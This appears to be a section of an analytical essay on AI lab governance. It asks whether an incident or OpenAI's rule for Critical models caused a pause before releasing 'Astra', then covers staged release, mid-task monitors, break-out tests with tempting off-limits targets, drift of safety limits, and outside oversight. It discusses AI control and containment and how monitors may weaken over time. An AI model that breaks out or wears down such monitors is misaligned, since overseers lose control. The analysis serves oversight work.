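### Whether the rule or the incident caused the pause

OpenAI's framework already required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. The company could therefore have slowed down because of this rule, the incident, or both.

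The timing suggests that the Hugging Face incident prompted the slowdown. OpenAI paused some work immediately afterwards, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that staff had described a deliberate slowdown earlier in the same week, before the company announced its finding about Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made them more urgent. A company has reason to prefer that account, since following a plan sounds better than responding to an accident. Two weeks later, a spokesperson told Fortune that Astra was late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face", and because OpenAI then took extra time to make the launch safe.

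The scope of the new monitoring helps to separate the effects of the incident from those of the rule about Critical models. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The rule can't explain this requirement, because Sol was rated only High. On 7 August OpenAI also began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, which the finding about Astra does explain. So the incident seems to have caused the general pause and the wider monitoring, while the rule added restrictions on Astra.

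The rule would have been stronger if OpenAI had finished it. In 2025, the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra reached that level. It then had to work out in a few weeks what a Critical model required, with a valuable product waiting, which is when a company is most tempted to decide that its safeguards are adequate. The incident helped here too, because OpenAI based one of Astra's main safety tests on it.

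However, the rule probably kept OpenAI from treating the incident as already fixed. Without a Critical threshold, the company could have spent two weeks strengthening its research systems and then released Astra on the usual terms. The written threshold gave staff a reason to raise the matter again and reporters something to ask about.

The incident gave OpenAI reason to raise its estimate of *p* in the acceptance rule. A company would then add more safeguards even if its caution factor *k* stayed the same, so none of this shows that OpenAI became less willing to bear risk.

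### Stronger safeguards on a more dangerous model

OpenAI released Astra in steps. A limited set of organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also made Astra refuse more cyber requests from accounts it considered risky and added a monitor that can stop the model mid-task.

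Barkett and colleagues recommend that a developer move to each new stage of a release only when it has positive evidence that doing so is safe. OpenAI's plan for the hacking abilities roughly matches this, because the company intended to widen access once it was confident in the model's behaviour. The general release looks more like it followed a timetable, since a few days is little time to learn from the first users.

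Risk can rise even when safeguards improve. Rasmussen warns that when engineers widen a safety margin, people tend to adapt and use it up, citing anti-lock brakes as an example. Suppose a new model is four times as dangerous as the last one, but its safeguards let through half as large a share of the danger. The remaining risk doubles, although the company can truthfully say that its protections have never been stronger. OpenAI showed that Astra was better behaved than Sol and harder to misuse, but it didn't publish the estimates needed to tell whether the remaining risk had risen or fallen.

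### What can hold a limit in place

Rasmussen doubted that safety campaigns could stop drift for long, because they work only while someone keeps pushing against the pressure to save money. The effect of an incident like the one in July may also fade as people forget it. Rasmussen preferred to make the edge of safe operation visible, so that people could learn to work near it without crossing it. OpenAI's tests with tempting off-limits targets do something similar for AI, since they reveal when a model would break out but keep it from reaching anything real.

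The law can make it harder to loosen a limit quietly. California's SB 53 requires large developers that materially change their safety frameworks to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, though they can still weaken the frameworks. Detailed legal limits would be firmer, but Rasmussen notes that US regulators typically needed six to ten years to write such rules, far longer than a generation of AI models lasts. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants the voluntary frameworks to become mandatory and be enforced by outside auditors, governments and international bodies. Enforcement can also weaken. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on the US regulator's behalf, and managers at the regulator overruled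 engineers who objected.

Published reports let outsiders compare what a company promised with what it did. OpenAI announced its finding about Astra the day after reaching it, and admitted in its August statement that it had not monitored all its training runs. But a developer largely chooses what to report. Kahn writes that evidence of another incident involving OpenAI's agents emerged in early September, and that the company had not disclosed it.

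Outside reviewers depend on the developer for access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this at the top of its report. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists an evaluation of two Chinese developers' models, DeepSeek and Qwen, that METR carried out without the companies' involvement. Reviewers can easily do this when anyone can download the model, but they can't examine a secret model or an internal monitoring system unless the company gives them access. The assessors who began working inside OpenAI in November have agreed rules on publication, so their first critical report should show how independent they are.

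Staff often know about a loosened limit before anyone else does. Leike's resignation made public the Superalignment team's shortage of computing, less than a year into a four-year promise. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged such criticism. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company. After the report, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from those promises. Managers can still overrule staff who speak up, as they did when the Challenger engineers raised concerns through the proper channels. Barkett and colleagues therefore want companies to answer safety objections in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of command that is trying to launch.

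Customers can make a company fix faults they notice, but they also push it to loosen safeguards, which many of them experience mainly as interruptions. OpenAI warned that Astra's protections would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and promised to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Some of these changes will be improvements. But a customer whose task is stopped for no good reason will complain at once, while nobody reports an attack that the same safeguard prevented. If OpenAI adjusts its monitors mainly in response to complaints, the monitors will gradually stop less, as Rasmussen's theory predicts.
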